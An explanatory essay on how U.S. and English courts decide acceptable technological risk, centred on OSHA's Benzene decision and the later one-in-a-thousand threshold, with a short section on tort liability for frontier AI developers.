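# How courts decide what technological risk is acceptable, and what that means for AI

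## How questions of acceptable risk reach a court

Acceptable risk is the amount of danger that a society lets a technology or industry impose on people in return for its benefits. Cars, medicines and chemical plants all kill some people, but no country bans them outright for that reason. Legislatures and regulators set many of the limits openly, such as a maximum concentration of a solvent in factory air or a required crash test for every new car. Courts also set limits, mostly without saying so. When judges strike down an exposure limit, or a jury decides that a manufacturer was careful enough, they allow some level of danger. That level is the legal system's de facto tolerance, whether or not anyone has declared it acceptable.

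A court can rule on a technological risk only when somebody brings a case. The kind of case determines who may bring it, what the judge may order, and whether the dispute is about a future danger or a past injury. Most disputes over technological risk are challenges to a government agency's safety rule, claims for damages, requests for an injunction, or complaints by one state about another state's trade restriction.

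### Challenging a safety rule

Legislatures seldom write safety limits themselves. In the United States, Congress left workplace hazards to the Department of Labor, which acts through the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Under *Occupational Safety and Health Standards*, a section of the 1970 Act on workplace safety, OSHA publishes a proposed rule and gives interested people thirty days to comment. If someone objects and asks for a hearing, the agency holds one. It then issues the rule, which the statute calls a standard, and publishes its reasons. Anyone whom the standard may adversely affect then has just under sixty days to petition a federal court of appeals. The standard stays in force during the case unless the court orders otherwise.

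Workers and employers both use this right. In the 1974 case *Industrial Union Department v. Hodgson*, a trade-union body asked the court to review a limit on asbestos dust. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration*, an industry body petitioned the court, and the United States Chamber of Commerce joined on its side. Unions typically argue that a limit leaves too much danger in place, while employers typically argue that the agency has too little evidence for it.

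The Administrative Procedure Act, part of the U.S. Code title *Government Organization and Employees*, sets out what a court can do about a federal rule. The court can postpone a rule to prevent irreparable injury. It can set the rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its powers or skipped a required procedure. It can also compel an agency to act when the agency has unlawfully withheld action or delayed it unreasonably, which is the remedy for people who want a rule where none exists. None of these powers lets judges write their own limit. Such review concerns future harm, since some of the workers whom a standard will protect have not yet taken the job, but the judges assess the danger only from the record that the agency compiled.

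Courts uphold OSHA's findings of fact if "substantial evidence" in that record supports them. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court defined this as more than a scintilla, meaning evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept as adequate to support a conclusion", and said the threshold "is not high". The case concerned a former construction worker who had applied for disability benefits. An expert testified that the economy had 240,000 bench assembler jobs and 120,000 sorter jobs that he could still do, but she declined to hand over the private surveys behind part of her figures. The Court ruled that her refusal did not automatically disqualify her testimony.

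The test fits an exposure limit less well than a count of existing jobs, because the count is a matter of fact while the limit rests partly on prediction and partly on policy. The judges in *Hodgson* complained that Congress had created serious problems for a reviewing court with its "quick answer" to a "legislative stalemate", and they concluded that courts would need some latitude.

### Claiming damages

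A claim for damages concerns harm that has already happened. An injured person, or the family of someone who has died, sues whoever they think is responsible, and the court can order the defendant to pay. Tort law, the law of wrongful injury outside contract, governs most such claims. In America it is mainly state law, and judges have made most of it case by case.

The most general claim in tort law is negligence, which is liability for carelessness. According to the UBC Wiki, a University of British Columbia site, courts have split negligence into two to five elements, usually four: duty, breach, causation and damage. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) explains how each of these applies to AI companies.

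*Duty* is a legal obligation to take care towards the person who suffered the harm. Modern courts define it broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others, and defendants rarely dispute that they owed it. But a passer-by has no duty to rescue a stranger, and people usually have no duty to stop someone else from doing harm.

*Breach* is a failure to take reasonable care, meaning the precautions that a reasonably prudent person would have taken in the circumstances. The standard is objective, so courts hold a newly licensed teenager and a racing driver to the same one. A defendant who followed industry custom can still be in breach if the whole industry takes too little care. Some judges decide how much precaution is enough with the Hand formula, which compares the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm it would prevent.

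*Causation* has two parts. The claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct, and that the connection was not too remote or unforeseeable to justify liability. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause. Choi observes that if a fully autonomous car drives into a barrier, few people will doubt that the autonomous driving caused the crash. Causation is harder to prove when the developer replies that no extra safety measure would have prevented the crash.

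*Damage* means an injury of a kind the law recognises, above all bodily harm or damage to property. Courts often dismiss claims for lost profits alone, or for distress without physical injury. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a ticket but owes nothing in negligence. Dangerous conduct therefore costs a defendant nothing in damages until somebody gets hurt. (Some claims, such as those for certain product defects, do not require proof of carelessness, but they too need an injury.)

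The claimant must normally prove all this by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely than not. English lawyers call this standard the balance of probabilities. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court called it the default in American civil litigation because it lets the two sides share the risk of error roughly equally. Courts require stronger proof when a statute or the Constitution demands it, and in a few unusual cases such as an attempt to take away someone's citizenship. The employees in *Carrera*, who were claiming overtime pay, wanted their employer to meet a heavier burden, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court disagreed, noting that the ordinary standard applies in discrimination cases, where employers also hold most of the evidence.

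Once a court has applied the standard of proof, it treats a disputed fact as either true or false. In the House of Lords case *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann described the law as a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1. A judge may not find that something might have happened. So a claimant ordinarily recovers in full if they prove each element to 51 percent, and recovers nothing if they reach only 49 percent on any of them.

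### Asking for an order before the harm

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a defendant who disobeys risks punishment for contempt. People who fear an injury can ask for one, such as the neighbours of a planned plant, an environmental group or sometimes a government. A judge can grant a temporary injunction to prevent changes until trial, and a permanent one afterwards. Like the review of a safety rule, these cases concern future harm, but the court usually has no agency findings to start from. In an American federal court, the applicant ordinarily has to show that the harm is likely and that money paid later would not repair it. Money plainly cannot repair a death, but it is harder to show that harm is likely when a technology has not yet hurt anyone.

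English child-protection law is unusually clear about how the gravity of a feared harm affects the likelihood needed to act on it. A court can remove a child from home because of harm that has not happened yet. In *Re S-B (Children)*, decided in 2009, the UK Supreme Court explained that a smaller chance is enough to justify acting when the fear is that the child will be killed than when it is that the child will not be sent to school. The prediction must still rest on proven facts. In *In re B*, where a judge could not decide whether alleged abuse had taken place, the House of Lords held that allegations the court has not found true cannot be the basis for asserting a current risk of the same harm. Past events must therefore be proved more likely than not, although the harm predicted from them can be less likely than that. Care proceedings have their own statute, and judges in technology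 cases do not have to copy its test, but a judge asked to prevent a feared accident must also decide how likely it needs to be, given its gravity, and what facts can support the prediction.

### Complaining about another state's trade restriction

When a country bans a foreign product as unsafe, such as beef from cattle treated with hormones, the exporting country may object that the danger is a pretext or that the evidence is missing. Only governments can take such complaints to the World Trade Organization (WTO), though companies often press them to do so. A panel of trade specialists hears the case and, if it finds a breach, recommends that the importing state bring the measure into line with the treaty. The panel cannot annul the ban or award damages for lost sales, but if the state does not comply, the WTO can authorise trade retaliation, such as higher tariffs. Because the importing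 state is defending itself against a harm it expects, the panel decides whether the state had a sufficient scientific basis for its restriction.

### What a court decides and what it says in passing

Only part of a judgment binds anyone beyond the parties. This part, the holding, is the ruling on a point of law that the court needed to decide the case, and lower courts must follow it. Everything else is dicta, which later judges may find persuasive but are free to ignore.

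In the overtime case, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ordinary standard of proof applies when an employer claims that a worker is exempt from overtime rules. Its comments on citizenship were not part of the ruling, because nobody's citizenship was in question. It left a lower court to decide whether these employees were exempt. The Court ruled just as narrowly in the disability case. It rejected a blanket rule against experts who withhold their data, and expressly did not decide whether this expert's testimony was good enough.

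Dicta, the remarks in a judgment that the court did not need to reach its result, can still cause confusion. Some in English judgments had suggested that the standard of proof might rise with the seriousness of the alleged misconduct. The confusion lasted until 2008, when the House of Lords reaffirmed the simple balance of probabilities in *In re B*. A reader who finds a number in a judgment about risk has to ask whether the court needed it to reach its result.

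### Measuring a risk

The same danger can look large or small depending on whether one measures individual or aggregate risk. Individual risk is the chance that one exposed person is harmed over a stated period. Aggregate risk is the expected number of people harmed, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the number of people it would harm. If a chemical gives each worker a one in a thousand chance of a fatal cancer, the individual risk is the same in a workforce of 200 as in a workforce of a million, but the expected number of deaths is 0.2 in the first and 1,000 in the second.

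A catastrophe can have a high aggregate risk even when the risk to each individual is very low. If an accident had a one in 10,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill ten million people, the aggregate risk would be 1,000 expected deaths a year. In a world of eight billion people, the individual risk would be one in eight million a year, which most people would ignore. The 1,000 deaths are also only an average, because the accident would kill nobody in almost every year and ten million people in the year it happened.

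The period matters just as much. The workplace statute tells OSHA to protect an employee who has regular exposure to a toxic substance "for the period of his working life", and the agency conventionally takes a working life to be 45 years. Its risk figures are therefore lifetime figures, including the one in a thousand that the Supreme Court mentioned in its Benzene decision of 1980, on a workplace chemical. To turn that into an annual risk, divide by 45:

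0.001 ÷ 45 ≈ 0.000022, or about one in 45,000 a year.

A worker with a 99.9 percent chance of escaping harm for all 45 years faces a constant yearly risk of one in 44,978. Dividing one in a thousand by 45 gives one in 45,000, so simple division is good enough for small risks. Confusing the yearly risk with the 45-year risk is a much bigger mistake, because a risk of one in a thousand *every year* builds up over 45 years to 4.4 percent, or about one in 23.

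### Frontier AI and the gap in regulation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A model is a mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Older commercial models did one job, such as steering a car. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that newer models first learn from much of the text on the internet. They can then write software, help with research or serve customers, and increasingly can carry out plans of their own. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the leading models. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that such a system causes or enables harm on the scale of a disaster. Ramakrishnan counts biological catastrophe among the most salient of these dangers, and also reports Anthropic's claim that one of its models found thousands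 of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, a skill attackers could also use. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), published before New York's RAISE Act was enacted, described the bill as covering mass casualties, billion-dollar damage and autonomous criminal behaviour.

Few rules yet protect the public from these dangers. California and New York now require developers of frontier models to report incidents and to publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities they treat as dangerous and the safeguards they will apply. Ramakrishnan still calls American regulation in advance of harm "anemic" and concludes that, until it improves, tort law will largely govern frontier AI. In his view, ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. AI Frontiers likewise expected AI harms to be left to the courts by default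 unless Congress sets clear rules, and warned that judges without technical expertise would shape the technology in unintended ways.

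## Significant risk: the Benzene decision of 1980

The one-in-a-thousand figure comes from *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. Benzene is a liquid used in motor fuels, solvents, detergents and pesticides, and heavy exposure to it causes leukaemia. In 1978 OSHA cut the amount that employers could allow in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1. Industry groups challenged the new limit, a federal court of appeals struck it down, and in 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld that ruling by five votes to four. The five Justices in the majority disagreed about the reasons, so no opinion had a majority behind all its reasoning. Justice Stevens wrote the leading opinion, known in such cases as a plurality opinion.

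### How OSHA arrived at 1 ppm

OSHA had adopted the 10 ppm limit in 1971, when the main worry was blood disorders. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, these could follow from persistent exposure above 25 to 40 ppm. By 1976, OSHA's research arm had concluded from studies of heavily exposed workers that benzene also causes leukaemia. Some of those workers were Turkish shoemakers who breathed air with 150 to 650 ppm of benzene in badly ventilated rooms.

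The evidence at 10 ppm was much weaker. A government study of two Ohio plants found seven leukaemia deaths where 1.4 were expected, but concentrations there had sometimes reached hundreds of parts per million. Only a Dow Chemical study found extra leukaemia at low levels, with three deaths among 594 workers where 0.2 were expected. The three had apparently never worked with more than 2 to 9 ppm. Dow's researchers did not treat this as proof, because the men had probably handled other carcinogens and because workers with much heavier exposure had no leukaemia deaths.

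OSHA filled the gap with a general policy on carcinogens. Unless someone demonstrated a safe level of exposure, the agency assumed that none existed and set the limit at the lowest feasible level, meaning the lowest the industry could reach with available technology and still survive financially. When it proposed the benzene rule, it invited comments on whether 1 ppm was the lowest feasible limit, but not on whether 10 ppm was dangerous. OSHA estimated that the rule would cost $266 million for equipment, about $200 million in first-year operating costs and $34 million a year after that, and would lower the exposure of about 35,000 workers.

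### The plurality's argument

The 1970 Act defines a safety standard as one "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment". Stevens reasoned that a rule can be necessary to make a workplace safe only if the workplace is not already safe, so OSHA must find that the workplace is unsafe before issuing any permanent standard. But "safe" does not mean free of risk. Few people would call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe, though both carry some risk. Stevens concluded that a workplace is unsafe only if it threatens workers with a significant risk of harm, and that OSHA must also find that a change in practices can remove or reduce that risk.

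The government relied on another provision, which tells OSHA to set the standard for toxic substances that best assures, "to the extent feasible", that no employee will suffer material impairment of health. The government read this as requiring OSHA to remove every risk of serious harm, however small, as far as it could without ruining an industry. Stevens pointed out that Congress had softened an earlier draft after Senator Dominick asked whether employers would have to protect their staff from Florida's mosquitoes. OSHA had not followed its own reading, since it excused employers from monitoring and medical examinations below 0.5 ppm, largely because the benefits were too small to justify the cost. Government scientists had listed 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens, and Stevens worried that OSHA's theory would justify costly rules for any that were proven, even if almost nobody benefited.

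Stevens then put the burden of proof on OSHA, which had to show that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm presented a significant risk. Whoever proposes a rule normally carries this burden, and Congress had shifted it to manufacturers for pesticides but not for workplace chemicals. "More likely than not" applies to whether a significant risk exists, and a given worker's chance of dying from benzene can be far below 50 percent and still be significant.

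At page 655 Stevens gave two examples of how large a risk might have to be to be significant. A one in a billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But if regularly inhaling gasoline vapour that was 2 percent benzene carried a one in a thousand chance of death, "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant" and take steps to reduce or eliminate it.

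The first example gives the risk of a single drink and the second gives the risk of repeated exposure, so the millionfold difference between their odds is misleading. Someone who took one such drink a day for 45 years would have 16,425 of them and face a total risk of about one in 61,000, which is about 61 times smaller than one in a thousand. Stevens gave no period for the gasoline example, although the Act refers to a working life.

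He qualified the examples by saying that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that OSHA did not have to calculate the exact probability of harm or show anything close to scientific certainty. It could use conservative assumptions that risked too much protection rather than too little, provided reputable scientists supported them. In a footnote he accepted that whether a given level of risk is significant is largely a policy judgment, which OSHA makes first. Chief Justice Burger, who joined the opinion, added that the agency could leave alone *de minimis* risks, those so small that the law disregards them.

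### Who voted for what

| Point | Justices in favour | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| The 1 ppm limit is invalid | Stevens, Burger, Stewart, Powell, Rehnquist | 5 |
| OSHA must first find a significant risk | Stevens, Burger, Stewart, Powell | 4 |
| The "more likely than not" passage and the one-in-a-thousand example | Stevens, Burger, Stewart | 3 |
| Costs must bear a reasonable relationship to benefits | Powell | 1 |
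| Congress unlawfully delegated the choice | Rehnquist | 1 |
| The limit is valid | Marshall, Brennan, White, Blackmun | 4 |

The famous number therefore had only three votes. It was an illustration, and the Court did not need it to reach its result. In a later part of the opinion, which Powell did join, Stevens expressly declined to say what facts would establish a significant risk.

Even the requirement of a significant risk had only four votes, one short of a majority. The four dissenters rejected it, and Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote against the limit, doubted that the Act's definition of a standard restrained OSHA in this way. OSHA nonetheless later based its practice on both the requirement and the number.

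### Two deaths every six years

An industry witness had tried to estimate the danger at existing exposure levels. He drew a dose-response curve, which plots the risk of disease against the amount of exposure, and extended it from the heavily exposed workers down to low doses. He concluded that the new limit would prevent at most one leukaemia death and one other cancer death every six years. Stevens gave the population as about 30,000 workers, which makes the individual risk:

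2 ÷ (30,000 × 6) = one in 90,000 a year

45 ÷ 90,000 = one in 2,000 over a working life

This risk is half of one in a thousand, or 15 deaths among the 30,000 workers over 45 years.

Stevens never called one in a thousand the minimum for a significant risk, so his examples don't settle whether one in 2,000 is significant. It is, though, much closer to his gasoline example than to his glass of water, even for someone who drinks a glass every day. He also considered that OSHA might have thought two lives every six years worth saving, and he did not say that this would have been unreasonable. He objected that OSHA had made no such finding, because it believed it had to choose the most protective feasible limit whatever the size of the risk. If the agency had called one in 2,000 significant and explained why, his opinion would have offered few grounds for rejecting that finding.

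The estimate was also weak. Marshall noted in his dissent that the witness had called his own data "lousy" and the result "slightly better than a guess". The witness assumed that the quarter of the Ohio workers whom researchers could not trace were all alive and would never develop leukaemia, which made the danger look smaller. He also assumed that the Ohio workers breathed around 100 ppm. Marshall cited evidence of much lower levels, which would make benzene more dangerous per unit of exposure than he estimated, but Stevens cited a report of levels up to 1,000 ppm at one of the plants, which would make it less dangerous. If the true risk was twice the estimate, it was one in a thousand.

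Other hazards were far easier to classify. OSHA had calculated that coke ovens, which heat coal to make fuel for steelmaking, caused more than 200 excess deaths a year among 21,000 workers. That is about one worker in 105 each year, more than 800 times the industry's figure for benzene.

### Powell on costs

Justice Powell agreed that OSHA needed to find a significant risk but did not think it always had to put a number on that risk. If no known method could produce a reasonable estimate, the agency could rely on the weight of expert opinion. He thought the question was close but decided that OSHA had not proved its case on this record.

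He would also have required OSHA to show that the costs of a standard bore a reasonable relationship to its benefits. He argued that thousands of substances pose arguably significant risks, and that an industry that spends heavily on one of them has less left for the others. A regulator who ignores cost could therefore end up with less safety overall.

The benzene figures show why this worried him. Equipment and first-year costs came to about $82,000 per protected worker in the refineries that produced benzene, but only $1,390 in rubber manufacturing. On the industry's estimate, the rule would prevent one death every three years, so the $34 million in recurring annual costs alone would come to $102 million per death prevented. (That leaves out any benefit from preventing other blood diseases.)

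Marshall replied that "feasible" ordinarily means achievable, and does not require the benefits to be worth the cost. When Congress wanted agencies to balance costs against benefits, it had said so, as in the Flood Control Act of 1936. He also thought the cost-per-worker figure was misleading, because most of the spending would happen once and would protect future employees too. He added that OSHA had expressly found the costs justified. Powell answered that the agency had stated this conclusion without explaining how it reached it.

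### Rehnquist on delegation

Justice Rehnquist saw the main question as whether society may ever accept some statistical deaths because preventing them costs too much. He thought that elected representatives had to answer it, and that Congress had avoided doing so with the phrase "to the extent feasible", which he called a "legislative mirage". Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may give an agency discretion only if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. Rehnquist found no such principle in the provision, and would have struck it down as applied to any substance without a known or achievable safe level.

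Marshall thought Congress had already made the choice by putting worker health first, limited only by what was technologically and economically achievable. In his view, this gave OSHA more guidance than many other agencies had. Stevens instead used the constitutional doubt as a reason to read the Act narrowly, so that OSHA could regulate only significant risks. This answers Rehnquist only in part. If deciding what counts as significant is largely a policy judgment, as Stevens conceded, OSHA still makes much of the choice that Rehnquist wanted Congress to make.

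The objection has not succeeded since. The Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935, according to the *Harvard Law Review* comment *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Commentators expected a revival after four Justices signalled support for one in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). The next challenge concerned a fund that telecommunications companies must pay into under rules set by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The challengers asked the Court to abandon the intelligible-principle test, according to the blog Notice & Comment. In June 2025 the Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, according to Gibson Dunn’s *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC’s Universal Service Fund* (2025). Justice Kagan found that Congress had supplied an intelligible principle, SCOTUSblog reports.

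### Marshall's dissent

Justice Marshall accused the plurality of inventing a requirement that Congress never wrote. Regulatory statutes routinely include clauses about what is "reasonably necessary or appropriate", and this one was already in the bill when senators complained that the bill would demand a risk-free world. None of them suggested that the clause resolved their complaint, and they dealt with it by adding other words, such as "material" before "impairment". Marshall also denied that OSHA had applied its carcinogen policy blindly, since it had heard 95 witnesses and compiled more than 50 volumes of evidence.

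Stevens answered the textual objection by arguing that the toxic-substances provision governs how strict a standard OSHA must choose, but that OSHA must first show it needs a standard. Under this reading neither provision is redundant, though it does not explain why nobody in the Senate debate mentioned the limit Stevens found.

Marshall's practical objection was that scientists could not yet measure the danger. Leukaemia can appear anywhere from two to more than twenty years after exposure, and few employers had kept records of their workers' past exposure. If courts insisted on a number, OSHA would have to do nothing or "deceive the public" with figures based on arbitrary assumptions. Either way, workers would bear the consequences of the uncertainty. Stevens replied that OSHA had not made a serious attempt to estimate the risk, because it had rejected the industry's curve partly because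 it believed only absolute safety was acceptable. Marshall took some comfort that at least five Justices, Powell and the four dissenters, accepted that OSHA could regulate a risk it could not quantify.

The companies argued that the Act's word "material" ruled out standards against very small risks. Marshall warned in response against looking only at the danger to each worker, because a substance that poses a small risk to any one employee can still kill many across a workforce. The plurality's two examples give only one person's odds, and Stevens did not say whether exposing more workers could make the same odds significant.

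### Cotton Dust: what happens once a risk is significant

The Benzene plurality left open whether OSHA had to weigh costs against benefits after finding a significant risk. The Court settled the question a year later in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), known as the Cotton Dust case. Textile companies had challenged a limit on cotton dust, which causes byssinosis, a disabling lung disease. Stevens had already cited the disease in Benzene as an unquestionably significant risk, since it affected up to 30 percent of the workers in some mill rooms.

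According to the U.S. Supreme Court, Justice Brennan wrote for a five-justice majority that included Stevens, and Powell took no part. The majority upheld the limit and read "feasible" to mean capable of being done. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *American Textile Mfrs. Inst., Inc. v. Donovan* (1981), the Court reasoned that Congress would have clearly asked for cost-benefit analysis if it had wanted it, as it had in other statutes. The law review article *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1983) quotes the Court's explanation that such analysis is not required by the Act "because feasibility analysis is."

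Much therefore depends on whether OSHA finds a risk significant. If it had found benzene's risk significant at one in 2,000, the companies could not have defeated the limit under Cotton Dust by arguing that $102 million was too much to spend on preventing one death. They would have had to show that the controls did not work or that the industry could not afford them. If OSHA had instead found the risk insignificant, the Benzene plurality's test would have barred it from imposing a new limit, even one that cost almost nothing.

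## How one in a thousand became a working threshold

After the Benzene decision, OSHA had to find a significant risk before it could set a limit, and it needed some way of deciding what counted as significant. It took up Stevens's gasoline example. In 1987, when it issued a rule on formaldehyde, a gas that manufacturers use in resins and fabric finishes, OSHA wrote that the Supreme Court had indicated that a reasonable person might well consider a risk of one in a thousand significant. Unions thought the formaldehyde limit too weak and challenged it. The judges who ruled in the D.C. Circuit's *UAW v. Pendergrass* (1989) observed that OSHA had made the example a "policy norm", and OSHA's lawyer acknowledged this at the hearing. (The D.C. Circuit is the federal appeals court in Washington, and it hears many disputes over agency rules.)

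OSHA treated a risk of one in a thousand as high enough that it had to regulate, but it did not treat every smaller risk as acceptable. It said only that a risk of about six in a million "may be approaching a level that can be viewed as safe". A risk of one in 10,000 lies between these figures, and OSHA had not settled how to classify it.

### What the new limits left in place

An early test of OSHA's method concerned ethylene oxide, a gas that hospitals use to sterilise instruments. OSHA used data on rats that breathed 10, 33 or 100 ppm to estimate the danger to people at other concentrations, assuming that no dose was completely safe. An association of companies that used the gas argued that the Benzene decision ruled out this assumption. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* (1986), because OSHA had used the assumption to produce a risk estimate,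 whereas it had made no estimate for benzene.

OSHA went on to make similar estimates for other substances. The D.C. Circuit reviewed its 1986 limit on asbestos in *Building and Construction Trades Department, AFL-CIO v. Brock* (1988). OSHA (2006) lowered the limit for hexavalent chromium, a form of the metal that causes lung cancer, and in 2016 it lowered the limit for silica, a mineral dust from rock, sand and concrete. Industry challenged the silica rule in the D.C. Circuit and lost in *North America's Building Trades Unions v. Occupational Safety & Health Administration* (2017). The table gives OSHA's estimates of the extra deaths among 1,000 workers exposed for 45 years at the old limit or the new one.

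| Substance and year of rule | Old limit | Deaths per 1,000 | New limit | Deaths per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethylene oxide, 1984 | 50 ppm | 63 to 109 | 1 ppm | 1.2 to 2.3 |
| Asbestos, 1986 (cancers) | 2 fibres per cubic centimetre | 64 | 0.2 fibres | about 6 |
| Chromium, 2006 (lung cancer) | 52 micrograms per cubic metre | 100 to 350 | 5 micrograms | 10 to 45 |
| Silica, 2016 (lung cancer) | 100 micrograms per cubic metre | 11 to 54 | 50 micrograms | 5 to 23 |
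| Silica, 2016 (silicosis and other non-cancerous lung disease) | 100 micrograms per cubic metre | 85 | 50 micrograms | 44 |

All the new limits leave a risk above one in a thousand, and most leave one far above that. The top of the chromium range is 45 deaths among 1,000 workers over 45 years, or one in a thousand every year. OSHA itself called the remaining chromium risk "still clearly significant", and it had already found significant risks at the new limits for ethylene oxide and asbestos.

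A finding of significant risk allows OSHA to start regulating, but how much risk remains afterwards depends on what engineers can do and what the industry can afford. OSHA chose 1 ppm for ethylene oxide because it could not show that employers could achieve anything lower, and it considered 0.2 fibres per cubic centimetre the lowest feasible level for asbestos. In 1994 it halved the asbestos limit to the lowest concentration that anyone could reliably measure, and found that a significant risk would still remain.

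The figures overstate the danger to most workers, because few people spend 45 years breathing the legal maximum. In the asbestos case, industry said the typical job lasted about five years and employers aimed for average exposures between a quarter and a half of the limit. The D.C. Circuit accepted the 45-year assumption because the Act protects even the rare employee who stays for a whole working life, but it warned that OSHA could not ignore a real gap between the legal limit and average exposure. Adjusting for either shorter jobs or lower exposure would not have brought the asbestos risk below one in a thousand. OSHA estimated three deaths per 1,000 workers from a single year at the old limit, and also from 45 years at half the new limit.

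OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit for benzene again in 1987, this time with an estimate of the risk. In the chromium rule, OSHA noted that the risk at chromium's new limit overlapped its estimate for benzene at the current limit. That implies a benzene estimate of at least 10 deaths per 1,000, or at least 20 times the one in 2,000 that the industry's witness had calculated for the higher exposures of the 1970s. In July 2025 OSHA proposed to relax the respirator requirements in its standards for benzene, formaldehyde and several other substances, but did not propose changing the exposure limits.

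### When OSHA has to go further

If a significant risk remains under a new limit, OSHA may have to do more. Its draft rule on ethylene oxide contained two limits, 1 ppm averaged over eight hours and 10 ppm averaged over 15 minutes. OSHA dropped the short-term limit after the White House budget office objected. OSHA argued that employers would have to control brief peaks anyway to meet the eight-hour limit. But a worker who breathes 20 ppm for 15 minutes and clean air for the rest of an eight-hour shift averages only 0.625 ppm, so an employer could meet the eight-hour limit without controlling that peak.

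The D.C. Circuit sent this part of the rule back to OSHA. Because the agency had found a significant risk at 1 ppm, it had to adopt a short-term limit if one was feasible and would reduce the risk further, unless it could get the same result another way.

In the asbestos case, the court applied the principle to any proposed safety measure. Judge Stephen Williams wrote that OSHA had a "duty to keep adding measures so long as they afford benefit and are feasible", until it no longer found a significant risk. Brake and clutch repair shops employed 93 percent of the exposed workers outside construction, and their air already averaged 0.06 fibres, but OSHA had not adequately explained why it did not set a limit of 0.1 for them. After these rulings, OSHA added a short-term exposure limit of 1 fibre, averaged over 30 minutes.

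Williams also protected OSHA from endless demands by requiring anyone who wants a stricter standard to show that the extra measure is feasible and would bring more than a *de minimis*, or trivial, benefit.

### The formaldehyde estimates

OSHA had cut the formaldehyde limit from 3 ppm to 1 ppm and concluded that the remaining cancer risk was not significant. The unions wanted 0.5 ppm or less. Two scientists' reanalysis of a study of 26,561 factory workers implied 8.64 deaths per 1,000 at 1 ppm, while estimates from a rat study ranged from 0.0056 to 2.64 per 1,000. Across both studies, the highest estimate was about 1,500 times the lowest, and one in a thousand fell between them.

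The rat study was too small to rule out a risk of one in a thousand at 2 ppm. About 200 rats breathed formaldehyde at each concentration, and 103 developed tumours at 14.3 ppm, two at 5.6 ppm and none at 2 ppm. But if the true risk at 2 ppm had been one in a thousand, a group of 200 would have had no tumours about 82 percent of the time. To rule out a risk of that size with 95 percent confidence, researchers would have needed about 3,000 rats with no tumours among them. Nearly 200,000 people worked with between 0.5 and 1 ppm of formaldehyde, so a lifetime risk of one in a thousand would mean about 200 deaths among them.

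OSHA therefore extended a curve from the high doses down to 1 ppm. Its most likely estimates ranged from 0.006 to 0.23 deaths per 1,000. Its cautious estimates, which on the model's assumptions had only a 5 percent chance of being too low, ranged from 1.3 to 2.64 deaths per 1,000. OSHA said it found no compelling argument for either kind of estimate, but its conclusion made sense only if it gave much more weight to the lower figures. The simple average of these four figures is just over one death in a thousand.

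The D.C. Circuit did not object to using the most likely estimate of a risk. It thought OSHA could leave caution for the later step of deciding whether that risk was significant. But the cautious estimates also assumed that risk at low doses fell in proportion to the dose, while the most likely estimates assumed it fell faster. OSHA had accepted that the proportional assumption is right when a chemical acts together with other carcinogens. It had also accepted strong evidence that formaldehyde acts together with wood dust, which many of the same workers breathe. The judges called OSHA's reasoning "impenetrable" and told it to reconsider. OSHA's *Final Rule on Occupational Exposure to Formaldehyde* (1992) lowered the limit to 0.75 ppm.

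The threshold helped the workers in this case, because if OSHA had never committed to a number, the unions would have found it much harder to show that the agency's conclusion did not follow from its own estimates.

### Limits for 428 substances at once

Assessing chemicals one at a time is slow. By 1988 OSHA had issued only 24 standards for individual substances, and it said it would need decades to review the chemicals already in use. In 1989 it tried to catch up with a single rule covering 428 substances. It estimated that the rule as a whole would prevent 683 deaths and 55,000 illnesses a year, but gave no separate estimate for most of the substances.

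Industry complained that the rule was based on too little evidence, and unions that it protected workers too little. In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Atlanta, largely agreed with both. Judge Fay accepted that OSHA could put many substances into one rule, but each limit needed its own supporting evidence. For bismuth telluride, OSHA seemed to have relied on a single study, which found almost no effects in animals exposed to several times the new limit. For vegetable oil mist, OSHA cited no study.

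OSHA did have risk estimates for two carcinogens, but these also counted against it. The new limits would still leave 3.7 deaths per 1,000 from carbon tetrachloride and 40 per 1,000 from vinyl bromide. OSHA called both risks significant and did not claim that lower limits were infeasible. It defended the limits by citing a shortage of time and staff. The court struck down the whole rule.

The court wanted OSHA to estimate the risk from each substance, or at least explain how serious it was, but did not demand proof that the risk reached one in a thousand. This takes work, so OSHA can do it for only so many chemicals. For those it never gets to, the risk tolerated in practice is whatever the 1971 limit leaves, and many chemicals have no limit.

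### How the wording changed

In the chromium rule, OSHA quoted Stevens's example accurately and then misdescribed it. It said that the risk under the old chromium limit far exceeded what a reasonable person, according to the Supreme Court, "might consider acceptable". Stevens had written that a reasonable person might consider a risk of one in a thousand *significant*. The error didn't affect the result, because 100 to 350 deaths per 1,000 workers is significant under either wording. Read literally, though, OSHA's wording makes one in a thousand a risk that workers should accept rather than one that justifies regulation.

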